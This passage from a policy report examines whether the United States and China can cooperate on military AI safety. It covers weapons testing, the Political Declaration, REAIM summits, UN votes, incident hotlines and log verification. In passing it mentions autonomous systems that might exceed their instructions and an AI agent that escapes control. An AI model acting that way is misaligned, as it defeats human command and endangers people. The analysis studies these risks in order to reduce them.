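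These published writings are a weak guide to practice. Researchers may describe a problem to get money to solve it, some authors may be repeating foreign debates, and censors decide what everyone else can read. Procurement records are closer to practice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), another study from the Georgetown centre, examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Contracts can show what the PLA buys and who sells it, but not how many test flights a drone must complete or who can overrule the tester. The published record therefore supports the claim that Chinese experts know about the risks, but does not show whether the PLA delays a weapon because of them.

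Chinese officials can read about the cuts to the American test office in the newspapers, while American officials can see almost nothing of Chinese testing. This imbalance could itself put pressure on both sides to cut corners, since each has some reason to assume that the other is doing so.

### Measures that last and measures that don't

Militaries are most likely to keep measures that quickly prevent losses to their own side and take little time in combat. Examples include devices that stop a munition from arming until it is well clear of its launch crew, protection against enemy takeover of a drone, and the code review mentioned at the start of this report. Rivalry makes some of these measures more valuable, for the reason Gallego gave. Ordinary competition also seems unlikely to weaken control over nuclear launch.

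Slow testing holds up much worse under competitive pressure because its drawbacks are immediate and visible, while its main benefit is preventing an accident, perhaps years later and under another defense secretary. The American record suggests that a military will keep testing but shorten its trials, combine the tester's job with the user's, and let independent oversight shrink. Some of this happened before the United States was at war with anyone who had comparable AI.

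Militaries will probably stop requiring human approval of each shot where it conflicts with defence. If 40 drones attack a base within one minute and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, he can approve only 12. Four officers could approve all 40, but if the enemy sends 80 drones, the base needs seven. The attacker chooses how many drones to send, and adding drones costs less than adding trained officers. American rules already let operator-supervised weapons defend bases without approval of each shot, so the pressure is to extend this exception from defence to attack. Approval should last longer for strikes on bridges and buildings, which don't move.

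The measures most likely to last under competitive pressure tend to do little for the other side, which limits their value for cooperation between rivals. A device that lets a drone recognise American aircraft protects Americans but not a Chinese fishing boat. Careful trials against civilian and neutral shipping would protect the fishing boat, but they are slow, and no American soldier dies if the Pentagon skips them. Area limits and abort commands are partial exceptions, because they protect a force from its own errors and also reassure the other side. Militaries give up little by keeping both in peacetime, when a clash is most likely to be an accident, but they give up much more once the enemy starts jamming.

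## The Political Declaration and China's absence from it

If armed forces want well-tested, controllable AI for their own reasons, rivals should find it easy to sign a text that commits them to little else. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the clearest test of that idea so far. China has not joined, even though most of the ten measures are things a competent military would do anyway, the declaration creates no legal obligations, and the United States invited every country to take part.

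### The ten measures

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace several measures in the declaration's November 2023 text to rules the Pentagon already had. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. Jenks advises the US Army's chief lawyer on the law of war.

| Group | What states should do | Closest US policy in 2023 | New for the Pentagon? |
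|---|---|---|---|
| Law and accountability | A: have their militaries adopt the principles | Pentagon AI principles | No |
| | B: take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep AI use lawful | Law of War Program | Mostly no |
| | C: have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | Senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for AI that isn't a weapon |
| | E: make sure personnel take appropriate care | Directive 3000.09 and the AI principles | No |
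| Testing and assurance | D: minimise unintended bias | AI principles | No |
| | F: let their own defence staff audit methods and data | AI principles | No |
| | H: give each system explicit, well-defined uses | AI principles | No |
| | I: test systems throughout their service lives | AI principles and Directive 3000.09 | No |
| Training | G: teach users and approvers a system's limits | Operator training under Directive 3000.09 | Partly, since it covers all military AI |
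| Safeguards | J: be able to respond to failures, for example by switching a system off | AI principles | No |

Measure C is probably the most demanding for the Pentagon. It covers any AI whose use could have serious consequences, which would surely include the program that recommended 200 buildings as targets. Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09's senior reviews as an example of Measure C in practice, but those reviews apply only to weapons. Under the second half of Measure B, states need only consider using AI to protect civilians better than the law requires.

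According to Steene and Jenks, the declaration's term "military AI capabilities" covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons. That breadth partly explains why "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks say that testing should be more rigorous where failures would do more damage, which is sensible, since payroll software needs fewer trials than a weapon. But the declaration sets no minimum amount of testing, even for weapons. An army that cut its drone trials from 3,000 flights to 300 could still call them appropriate and rigorous, so the declaration does little to protect slow testing from competitive pressure.

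Most of what is new in the Declaration is in the six commitments that follow the measures. Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures, announce their commitment publicly, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, support related efforts, keep meeting to discuss and refine the measures, and encourage other countries to take part. These commitments could turn a self-interested safety measure into a confidence-building measure, but a rival would learn little from them. Steene and Jenks stress that measure F gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to inspect its data or designs, and a government could release only generalities and claim to have kept its promise to release information.

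Very little of this conflicts with what Chinese officials say they want. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates a Chinese foreign ministry account of a February 2026 speech by Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official. Li called for compliance with humanitarian law, human control of weapon systems, and controls graded by category, an idea close to Steene and Jenks's view of testing. The clearest difference is over measure J. Steene and Jenks's example of a suitable safeguard is software that destroys a straying space rocket faster than a person could, whereas China said in its 2021 position paper that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

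### From launch to standstill

The United States announced the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states to join us in implementing international norms" (Reuters, *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military*, 2023). According to TNN Support's *Responsible use of AI in the military?*, the first version had 12 practices. One asked states to keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) dates the revised version to 9 November 2023. That version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

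Endorsements came quickly at first. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and the total had reached 47 by 22 November, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). It was 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended the two-day meeting. The participants planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A few more states may have joined later.

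The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it no longer promotes the declaration. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

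Many of the domestic rules behind the declaration, apparently including the 2023 testing rules, have outlasted the diplomacy. This is roughly what one would expect if the measures are in the Pentagon's own interest, because it would then have reason to test its drones without pressure from 53 other governments. The promise to release information has held up less well, judging by the test reports that disappeared from the Pentagon's website.

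### Why China stayed out

China does not appear to have publicly explained why it has stayed out of the declaration. Chinese officials have talked about related subjects, but analysts have had to infer its reasons.

In his speech, Li said that rules on military AI should rest on broad consensus, with the UN playing its due role, and that countries should give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage". Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, was blunter in a September 2026 Security Council debate on AI in general. He accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). These statements are good evidence of the objections Chinese officials are willing to make in public, but neither man was explaining a decision about the declaration.

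The simplest inference is that China did not want to endorse an American text. Steene and Jenks credit the declaration to US officials "along with allies and partners", and Jenkins invited other states to implement the norms after a version had already been written. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested in 2023 that China and Russia might have refused more because of who wrote the declaration than because of its content. But it also noted that Israel and Ukraine, both friendly with the United States, had not endorsed it, and thought this was because they were using AI in wars at the time. China was not at war, but its armed forces may also have wanted to remain free to decide how to use AI.

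Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* (November 2023) summarised a similar view from analysts, who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. On this reading, China prefers the UN at least partly to avoid commitments. This is hard to test, because a government that sincerely wanted a universal agreement would also ask for talks at the UN. But the declaration's measures are so loose that it is difficult to name a military option China would have lost by endorsing them.

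China similarly refused to endorse the third REAIM text in 2026. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, offered several explanations, which Geopolitechs summarises. According to Jin, China doubts vague phrases such as "responsible use" and thinks the existing framework could entrench Western dominance, since it has no mechanism to offset the lead of countries that started early. Jin also says that China is catching up quickly and wants room to develop its own systems. Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so Jin's account probably reflects arguments that are acceptable in Beijing, but it isn't a government statement.

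The suspicion about entrenchment is a weak criticism of the ten measures, because they don't restrict who may build what. A country with long experience of testing will find measure I easier to meet than a country without it, but that would be true of any rule about testing. The suspicion makes more sense when applied to future changes, because the endorsing states agreed to refine the measures and add new ones. A country that joins late may find that others have already defined "responsible" in a way that excludes its own weapons. That risk is also a reason to join early and argue over the definition.

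Jin also mentions secrecy. Military AI involves sensitive information, and each side fears that the other would break the rules undetected. China may be absent because it is unwilling to be transparent, even though the declaration requires little transparency. The Pentagon can point to a published directive to show how it carries out measure C. The Chinese armed forces apparently cannot, so an endorsement would invite questions they have so far avoided. Li did promise that China would "maintain policy transparency", but a government can publish its policy without disclosing how it tests drones.

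### A text that asks too little

By contrast, Jin also suggests that both powers saw limited value in signing the 2026 text because they considered it incomplete and without practical force. The same could be true of the declaration, and the earlier model helps show why.

If a military has already adopted a measure, the measure's benefits and drawbacks are the same whether or not its government signs, so they don't affect the decision to sign. That decision depends on b, the benefit of the signature itself, such as some reassurance for rivals and a seat at the meetings, and s, the political harm from endorsing a rival's text. The government signs only if b is greater than s. If b = 0.5 and s = 1, it doesn't sign, even if it already follows every measure.

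China did not stay out of the Declaration because of its obligations. Diplomats often weaken a text to attract more signatures, which works when a government objects to the obligations. Here, weakening the text further would leave s unchanged and probably reduce b, because a rival learns less from a promise that nobody could break. China also gets much of the benefit of safer American weapons without joining.

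Nobody can observe b or s, so this is only a possible explanation. But it shows why China's absence is poor evidence that China rejects the measures.

### The three REAIM texts

The REAIM summits are a useful comparison because the Netherlands and South Korea led them and the results belonged to neither rival. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes their record.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
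|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 at first, 40 by 26 February | No | No |

At the summit in The Hague, China endorsed the hosts' text but not the American declaration announced there. Both were non-binding. Signatories of the hosts' text said they would develop and use military AI in line with their legal obligations and in a way that did not undermine international security (IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*). China's choice is the best available evidence that authorship mattered, since the two texts shared a date, place and subject. However, the American declaration was also more specific about what militaries should do.

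China refused to endorse the Seoul text mainly because of its language about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, Just Security reports. Yet two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The wording may partly explain the difference. The Seoul text also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, which could include the software in an early-warning system, while the presidents' statement mentioned only the decision itself. Xi was also an equal author of that statement, whereas other countries had led the Seoul text.

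The 2026 text left out nuclear weapons altogether, and China still did not endorse it. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* repeats much of the declaration, including legal reviews, training, testing for defined uses and human responsibility. It goes further than the declaration by suggesting that governments share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, visit each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of these steps are voluntary, and several apply only where consistent with national security.

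The United States' absence was the larger change. Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the text, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. But several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that the United States and China also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

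Dawn's report and Jin's article describe the governments' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. That seems wrong for this particular text, because a government that alone follows voluntary suggestions, with exceptions for national security, gives its rivals almost no advantage. The description fits better if governments were worried about stricter rules that might follow.

### Votes at the United Nations

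If China objects mainly to texts written outside the UN, it should be more willing to support texts written within the UN. The General Assembly voted on three relevant resolutions in late 2025.

| Subject | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
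| AI in nuclear command systems (80/23) | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained |

China's record only partly fits its stated preference for working through the UN. It did not object to the general resolution on military AI, though the REAIM hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, had sponsored it. But it abstained on autonomous weapons and on a resolution that, according to the United Nations, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. China abstained on the nuclear resolution even though it was in China's preferred forum and its principle was close to what Xi had affirmed with Biden a year earlier.

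The United States voted for the 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, then opposed their successors. It objected mainly to the forum, saying that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Resolution 80/58 set up only a three-day meeting for governments to exchange views, but American diplomats objected that the meeting might lead to a "global governance regime", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States did not attend the meeting, which took place in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare (2026), in *UN members discuss AI military domain*.

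American diplomats therefore treated a mild UN text much as China had treated a mild American one. Each text contained a small request that could have started a process shaped by the other side or by a majority of other countries.

The two governments have sometimes agreed in UN talks, but not in a way that supports the case for cooperation. In the 2025 expert talks on autonomous weapons, most states wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons, so that the description would also cover weapons that only injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues report that China, the United States, Russia and Israel insisted on keeping it. The same talks produced the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which combines the Chinese emphasis on control with the American emphasis on judgment. A Dutch chairman introduced the phrase and most states liked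 it, but the United States denied that the law already required either control or judgment.

Those talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

### Authorship as a concession

The declaration's measures come close to the cooperation without concessions described in premise 4. China would have had to give up very little, and its officials endorse most of the same principles in their own speeches. But signing would itself have been a concession, because endorsing a rival's text means accepting the rival's right to define responsible behaviour. China had earlier resisted rules for naval encounters for a similar reason.

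Human control of nuclear weapons is the best illustration, because the United States and China both accepted language about it only when they issued it together. In Seoul, the United States supported such language and China rejected it. At the UN, the United States voted against it and China abstained.

Authorship can't explain all of this. The American administration changed between the second event and the third, and the new one generally disliked international rules on AI. The UN resolution also covered whole systems of command and communication, and tied its demand to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power was keen to discuss. And one sentence agreed by one pair of leaders is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that anyone who wants both countries to make the same promise should consider who drafts it as carefully as what it says.

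### What a text can do without China

The declaration may have been useful anyway. Its early endorsers included Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Many of these countries buy American weapons or train with American forces, so they have practical reasons to use the same standards for testing and operator training. A smaller country with no policy on military AI could use the ten measures as a first draft of one. Legal reviews and senior oversight might be new to such a country, though the Pentagon had been doing both for years.

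Supporters of this view can point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which neither the United States nor China joined. Bruun and colleagues mention it as a precedent for countries that want rules on autonomous weapons and cannot get them through the UN. The treaty persuaded many armies to destroy their mines. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. Even a successful agreement that the main rivals have not joined may therefore lose members when one of those rivals becomes threatening.

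Unlike the mine treaty, the declaration also lost its main organiser, after less than two years. RSIS thinks that middle powers can keep the REAIM process going, and Just Security hopes that its summits will take over the exchange of practices that the declaration's working groups began. Others doubt that such efforts should continue outside the UN. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI records the view that these efforts are useful but risk fragmentation and could undermine talks that include everyone.

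There is little public evidence that any country has delayed or changed a weapon because of the declaration. Some may have done this without announcing it, which would have made their weapons safer but not reassured anyone else. The declaration also has limited effect on encounters between American and Chinese craft in a disputed strait, because a Chinese patrol craft will follow its own navy's rules even if Japan or Australia adopts every measure.

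## What the United States and China could do together without giving up an advantage

The ten measures in the Political Declaration would have required the Chinese armed forces to give up almost nothing, yet China did not join. So premise 4, that rivals can cooperate without conceding anything, needs a definition of "concession" that covers more than weapons.

### Three tests of a concession

A step is a concession if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

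- Capability: does it leave a country's forces weaker relative to its rival's?
- Disclosure: does it reveal something that the rival could exploit?
- Appearance: will people at home or abroad see it as yielding?

A measure that avoids one disadvantage can still create another. Publishing a drone's test failures does not weaken the drone itself, and the public may admire the government's candour, but it shows the enemy how to hide from the drone. A private promise to add six months of trials reveals little and embarrasses nobody, but if only one country keeps the promise, that country falls six months behind.

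Committing to human control of nuclear weapons once posed a problem only of appearance, and only for China. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) notes that by 2022 the United States had declared that people must take part in every critical decision about nuclear use, and had made a similar commitment with Britain and France. China could have made the same commitment without giving up weapons or revealing secrets. But it might have looked as if Washington had talked Beijing into a promise that the United States had already made for its own reasons. Xi and Biden nevertheless affirmed the principle jointly later in 2024.

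Even asking for talks can look weak. Before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States was interested in AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and ways of evaluating models, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone, as reported by the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

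### Seven measures

| Measure | Capability | Disclosure | Appearance | What it could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel unilateral statements | Pass | Pass | Pass, since each side writes its own | Little, unless the statements are specific |
| Agreed terminology | Pass if vague; a precise definition could rule out weapons | Pass | Depends on who drafts it | Each side knows what the other has promised |
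| Incident hotline | Pass | Mostly pass, though a caller may have to admit a fault | Pass if both sides can call | A chance to explain an accident |
| Notification of autonomous exercises | Small loss of surprise | Mostly pass, since much is visible anyway | Difficult in disputed waters | Fewer misread movements |
| Exchange of testing methods | Uncertain, since it may improve the rival's weapons | Mostly pass | Pass if both sides teach and learn | Some meaning for the claim "we tested it" |
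| Exchange of accident data | Fail if the rival exploits the data | Fail, unless the data are old or general | Difficult, since it admits failure | A better estimate of the danger |
| Joint tests | Depends on the system | Fail for real weapons | Difficult | The strongest evidence of the seven |

These are judgements about peacetime, and a different weapon or a worse year in relations would change some of them.

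Parallel statements are the easiest option because neither government has to endorse the other's text. They can still count as confidence-building measures, since CNAS (2021) includes unilateral actions in its definition. But the two statements may not mean the same thing, a problem that already exists with the term "human control".

Agreed terminology is meant to solve that problem. Teams convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have met since 2019 and decided to write parallel glossaries, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the two sides still had no mutually agreed glossary by October 2025. The Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control more concretely, while the American side's terminology left the phrase out. Separate glossaries that give each side's actual definitions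 may be more useful to rivals than a vague shared one, because readers can see where the two sides differ. A precise shared definition could also mean giving up an advantage, for example if it required operators to be able to recall every munition.

A notice of an autonomous exercise might say that up to 20 uncrewed vessels will manoeuvre in a certain area from 6 to 9 May, some of them without remote control. Satellites and passing ships would reveal most of this anyway, so the notice would be useful mainly for its information about remote control, which a rival can't check. If China notified Washington of an exercise in waters that China claims, it might appear to be asking permission, so Beijing would probably find it easier to issue a general warning to all shipping. CNAS (2024) describes verifiable measures that build on existing sea and air safety rules as promising, but acknowledges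 that successful confidence-building measures have been rare.

Joint tests of real weapons would show each side how to defeat the other's. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whom aisafetychina also quotes, suggests narrow measures, including joint or parallel exercises based on scenarios. In a parallel exercise, the two navies could agree on a written scenario, such as two patrol craft meeting in a strait. Each would run it at home on its own software and report only whether either craft fired. Either navy could lie about the result, but one that ran the scenario honestly would still learn something useful about its own craft.

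### Why methods are easier to share than failures

An army can share its testing methods without revealing specific failure modes that an enemy could exploit. Suppose it sends 20 drones against 20 launchers, one drone per launcher. Each drone destroys its launcher 95% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the launcher is under one pattern of netting. An enemy who doesn't know this might use that netting on one launcher by chance and would lose about 18 launchers. If he read about the netting in a shared accident report, he would put it on all 20 and lose about two. If he learned only that the army requires 3,000 test flights and hides some data from its developers, he would still lose about 18.

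Sharing test methods carries some risk. A full list of test conditions also shows which conditions are missing, and an enemy who sees that snow isn't on the list could plan to attack in winter. An army could avoid this by explaining how its testers choose conditions without listing the ones they chose.

With most equipment, a fault is no longer much use to an enemy once engineers have fixed it in every unit. Faults in learned software are harder to fix completely. If engineers retrain the drone on pictures of one netting pattern, a similar pattern may still confuse it, and an enemy who has read the old accident report will know where to start looking.

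Some failures are safe to share. After a collision at sea, the rival already knows where and when it happened, so a navy gives little away by saying that the cause was a software fault, now corrected throughout the fleet. A navy that discovered in simulation that two patrol craft can provoke each other into firing could also warn its rival about the type of program involved, without saying whether its own craft had ever used it.

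### What the governments agreed in 2026

Most of what the two governments agreed in 2026 concerned talks and alerts, which are among the easier measures in the table. The Chinese foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to China in May. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since May 2024. The Chinese announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover, according to aisafetychina. Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but that aim has little to do with how either country's weapons behave.

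The September summit in Washington produced more detail. Before it, American officials had proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related incidents affecting national security. The official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes these points on AI and the armed forces:

- The two sides would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.
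- They would establish a communication channel for AI incidents.
- The two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

The White House fact sheet matches the first two points almost word for word, judging by the passages in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but it calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Each government therefore has its own name for the talks, which is an easy way to pass the appearance test.

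On 2 and 3 November, US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon said the officials had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but it announced no specific agreement.

A week later Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would put testing methods, which experts have wanted the two countries to discuss, on the official agenda, though for commercial models rather than weapons.

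It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. The Korea Times had interpreted the promised exchange as probably meaning the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which took place on 19 November.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

The day after the meeting, Bessent described the understanding on military AI to CNBC in three ways, which The Straits Times quotes. They are not equivalent:

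- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, Bessent's remark about "any military decisions" would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a launcher to attack, but his remark about launching an operation would let a president order a war and leave every later strike to software.

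The Chinese account is broader and less specific about who should do what. According to Global Times, which cites Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account reports what Xi called for but mentions neither an agreement nor military operations, so his words could apply to chatbots as well as missiles.

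The two accounts don't contradict each other. But neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar noted in late November in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They still have to decide which operations count as major and what a person must do to be "involved". No joint text appears to be public.

Bessent's wording also seems not to cover the kind of accident that worries many of the experts. Two patrol craft could escalate from lights to gunfire in 14 seconds without anyone having launched a major military operation.

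By the three tests, the understanding is hardly a concession. It rules out no identified weapon, reveals nothing, and can be described by each government in its own words. It did not stop Trump from rejecting global regulation of AI on the same trip. So Bessent is probably right that the understanding has nothing to do with competition, but mainly because it does not yet require anything a competitor would notice.

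A more detailed nuclear pledge would be more useful but harder to agree on. CNAS (2026) recommended moving talks about AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could decide what implementation means, and extending the talks to conventional weapons. An earlier proposal in Breaking Defense (2025) was that the presidents tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the pledge.

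### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published more specific ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) shortly before the September summit. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals.

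Sisson proposes that only people have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Her rule would fill a gap, because Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber capabilities. The two countries would probably give up little capability, because an attack on a nuclear power's command system is rare and grave enough that a leader should have time to approve it.

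The victim of a cyberattack sees the same malicious code whether or not a person launched it. A pledge by both countries that only people will start cyberattacks could even make a malfunction more dangerous, because the victim would have more reason to assume that somebody ordered the attack.

Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. The hotline might help by letting a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

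Jiang also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. His proposed red lines would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. The nuclear red lines resemble what Biden and Xi had already affirmed, so they should be the easiest to accept. The protection of infrastructure would be harder to agree on if it covered attacks that people order, since both militaries presumably want the option of cutting off an enemy's electricity.

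Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to aisafetychina. He prefers detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks, and wants to include the other nuclear powers.

Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department would be the obvious office to consider them, because it formally handles AI. In Washington, responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the Treasury secretary has been explaining the understandings to the press.

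### What confidence-building can do

The political scientist Erica Lonergan, in War on the Rocks, treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures. She says they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement. These limits are a good explanation of why both governments could accept them. She considers arms control much less promising, partly because cheating is hard to detect when the technology is general-purpose.

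Her case for trying anyway draws on Cold War precedent. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres to communicate about cyber crises as well. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A channel built for one danger can therefore be useful for another decades later, which is encouraging for military AI because nobody can list all its possible accidents in advance.

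Lonergan doesn't expect such measures to deter aggression. But once two countries share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them may give early warning. If a navy has announced every drone exercise for two years and then sends out 50 craft without notice, its rival should pay attention. The omission may be a clerical error, so the rival has reason to call and ask.

She also warns that negotiations can become an end in themselves and crowd out the practical benefits they were meant to bring. Events in 2026 give some grounds for that worry. Trump and Xi met three times, and two days before their Shenzhen meeting it was still unclear what would trigger an alert on the incident channel, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

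### Calls that nobody answers

The American and Chinese militaries already have a hotline, but it has a poor record in crises. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made limited use of it since, according to UA.News.

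Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, attributes part of this to the Chinese system. She says junior officers have no authority to take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A minor fault in a patrol craft could become a serious crisis in that time.

If Freeman is right, careful design could help a little. The governments could agree on a short form giving the place, the time, the type of system and whether its owner still controls it. A Chinese duty officer could have standing permission to accept and acknowledge the form without discussing anything. But the same hierarchy would still delay a Chinese message about a Chinese accident. The form also would not have helped in August 2022, when Beijing presumably closed the line to show its displeasure.

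A prompt message also has to be believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese drone attacked by accident. China would always report a real accident, but it would also claim an accident after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. The message therefore raises the chance of an accident only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent. Suppose China also grounds every drone of that type for two days, where the Americans can see it, and would send the message and ground the drones after every accident but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. The chance of an accident then rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. An incident agreement should therefore say what a government will do after an accident as well as whom it will call.

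It is also unclear whether a drone collision belongs on the new AI channel. Bessent described the channel as a way to send warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models. That seems to fit an escaped AI agent better than a naval accident. The military working group deals with crises in general. An officer who has just lost a drone shouldn't have to work out which of the two lines to use.

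### What each side could check

Drone software is harder to verify than a missile silo. A silo stays where a satellite photographed it, but software can change overnight, and an inspector who had read all of it would have to start again. Human control is even harder to verify, because a missile can follow the same course whether an officer or an automated system approved the launch.

Some promises need less checking than others. A government gains nothing by secretly breaking a rule it would follow anyway, as when a − c > d in the earlier model. A promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons is probably one of these. A promise to keep human approval for each shot during a drone attack slows firing, so a rival has good reason to doubt it. The promises that most need checking tend to be those whose violation leaves the least evidence.

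Outsiders can learn from published policy who must approve a weapon and which tests it should pass. They can also notice when a government changes its rules, as American lawmakers did with the Pentagon's test office. But they can't tell from published policy whether anyone follows the rules in a particular case, and China publishes much less of it than the United States does.

An observed exercise is better evidence, but while it can disprove some claims of human control, it can hardly confirm any. If 30 craft all turn towards a new target within two seconds of its appearance, no officer can have approved each turn. A slow response proves much less, because a programmer can add a delay. The owner also chooses what to demonstrate and can use other settings in a war.

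Preserved logs could help after an accident. The obvious worry is that a government would rewrite them, and cryptography offers a partial answer called a hash. This is a short string of characters that a program computes from a record. Any change to the record changes the string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the record from the string alone. Two navies could use hashes as follows:

1. Each patrol craft records what its sensors detect, what its software proposes and what orders it receives, with the time of each.
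2. Every hour, the navy computes a hash for each entry and sends the hashes to its rival. It first adds random digits to each entry, so that the rival can't guess a short entry and check the guess.
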